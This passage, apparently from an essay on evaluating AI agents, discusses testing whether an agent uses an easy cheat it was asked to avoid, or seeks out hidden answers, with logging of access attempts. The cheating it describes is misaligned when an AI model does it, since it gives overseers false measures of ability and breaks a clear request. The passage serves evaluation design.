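Results from a well-sealed benchmark are also weak evidence of what the same agent would do in a workplace where the files and credentials are within reach. One commenter on the forum proposal suggested testing this separately by giving the agent a task, telling it that a single line of code would reveal the answer, and asking it not to use that line because the purpose is to measure its ability. This would show whether a model respects a clear request when cheating is easy, but not whether it goes looking for answers,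 since the evaluator reveals where the answer is. To test that, the evaluator has to hide the answer and log every attempt to reach it, as Roth and colleagues did with Wordle.
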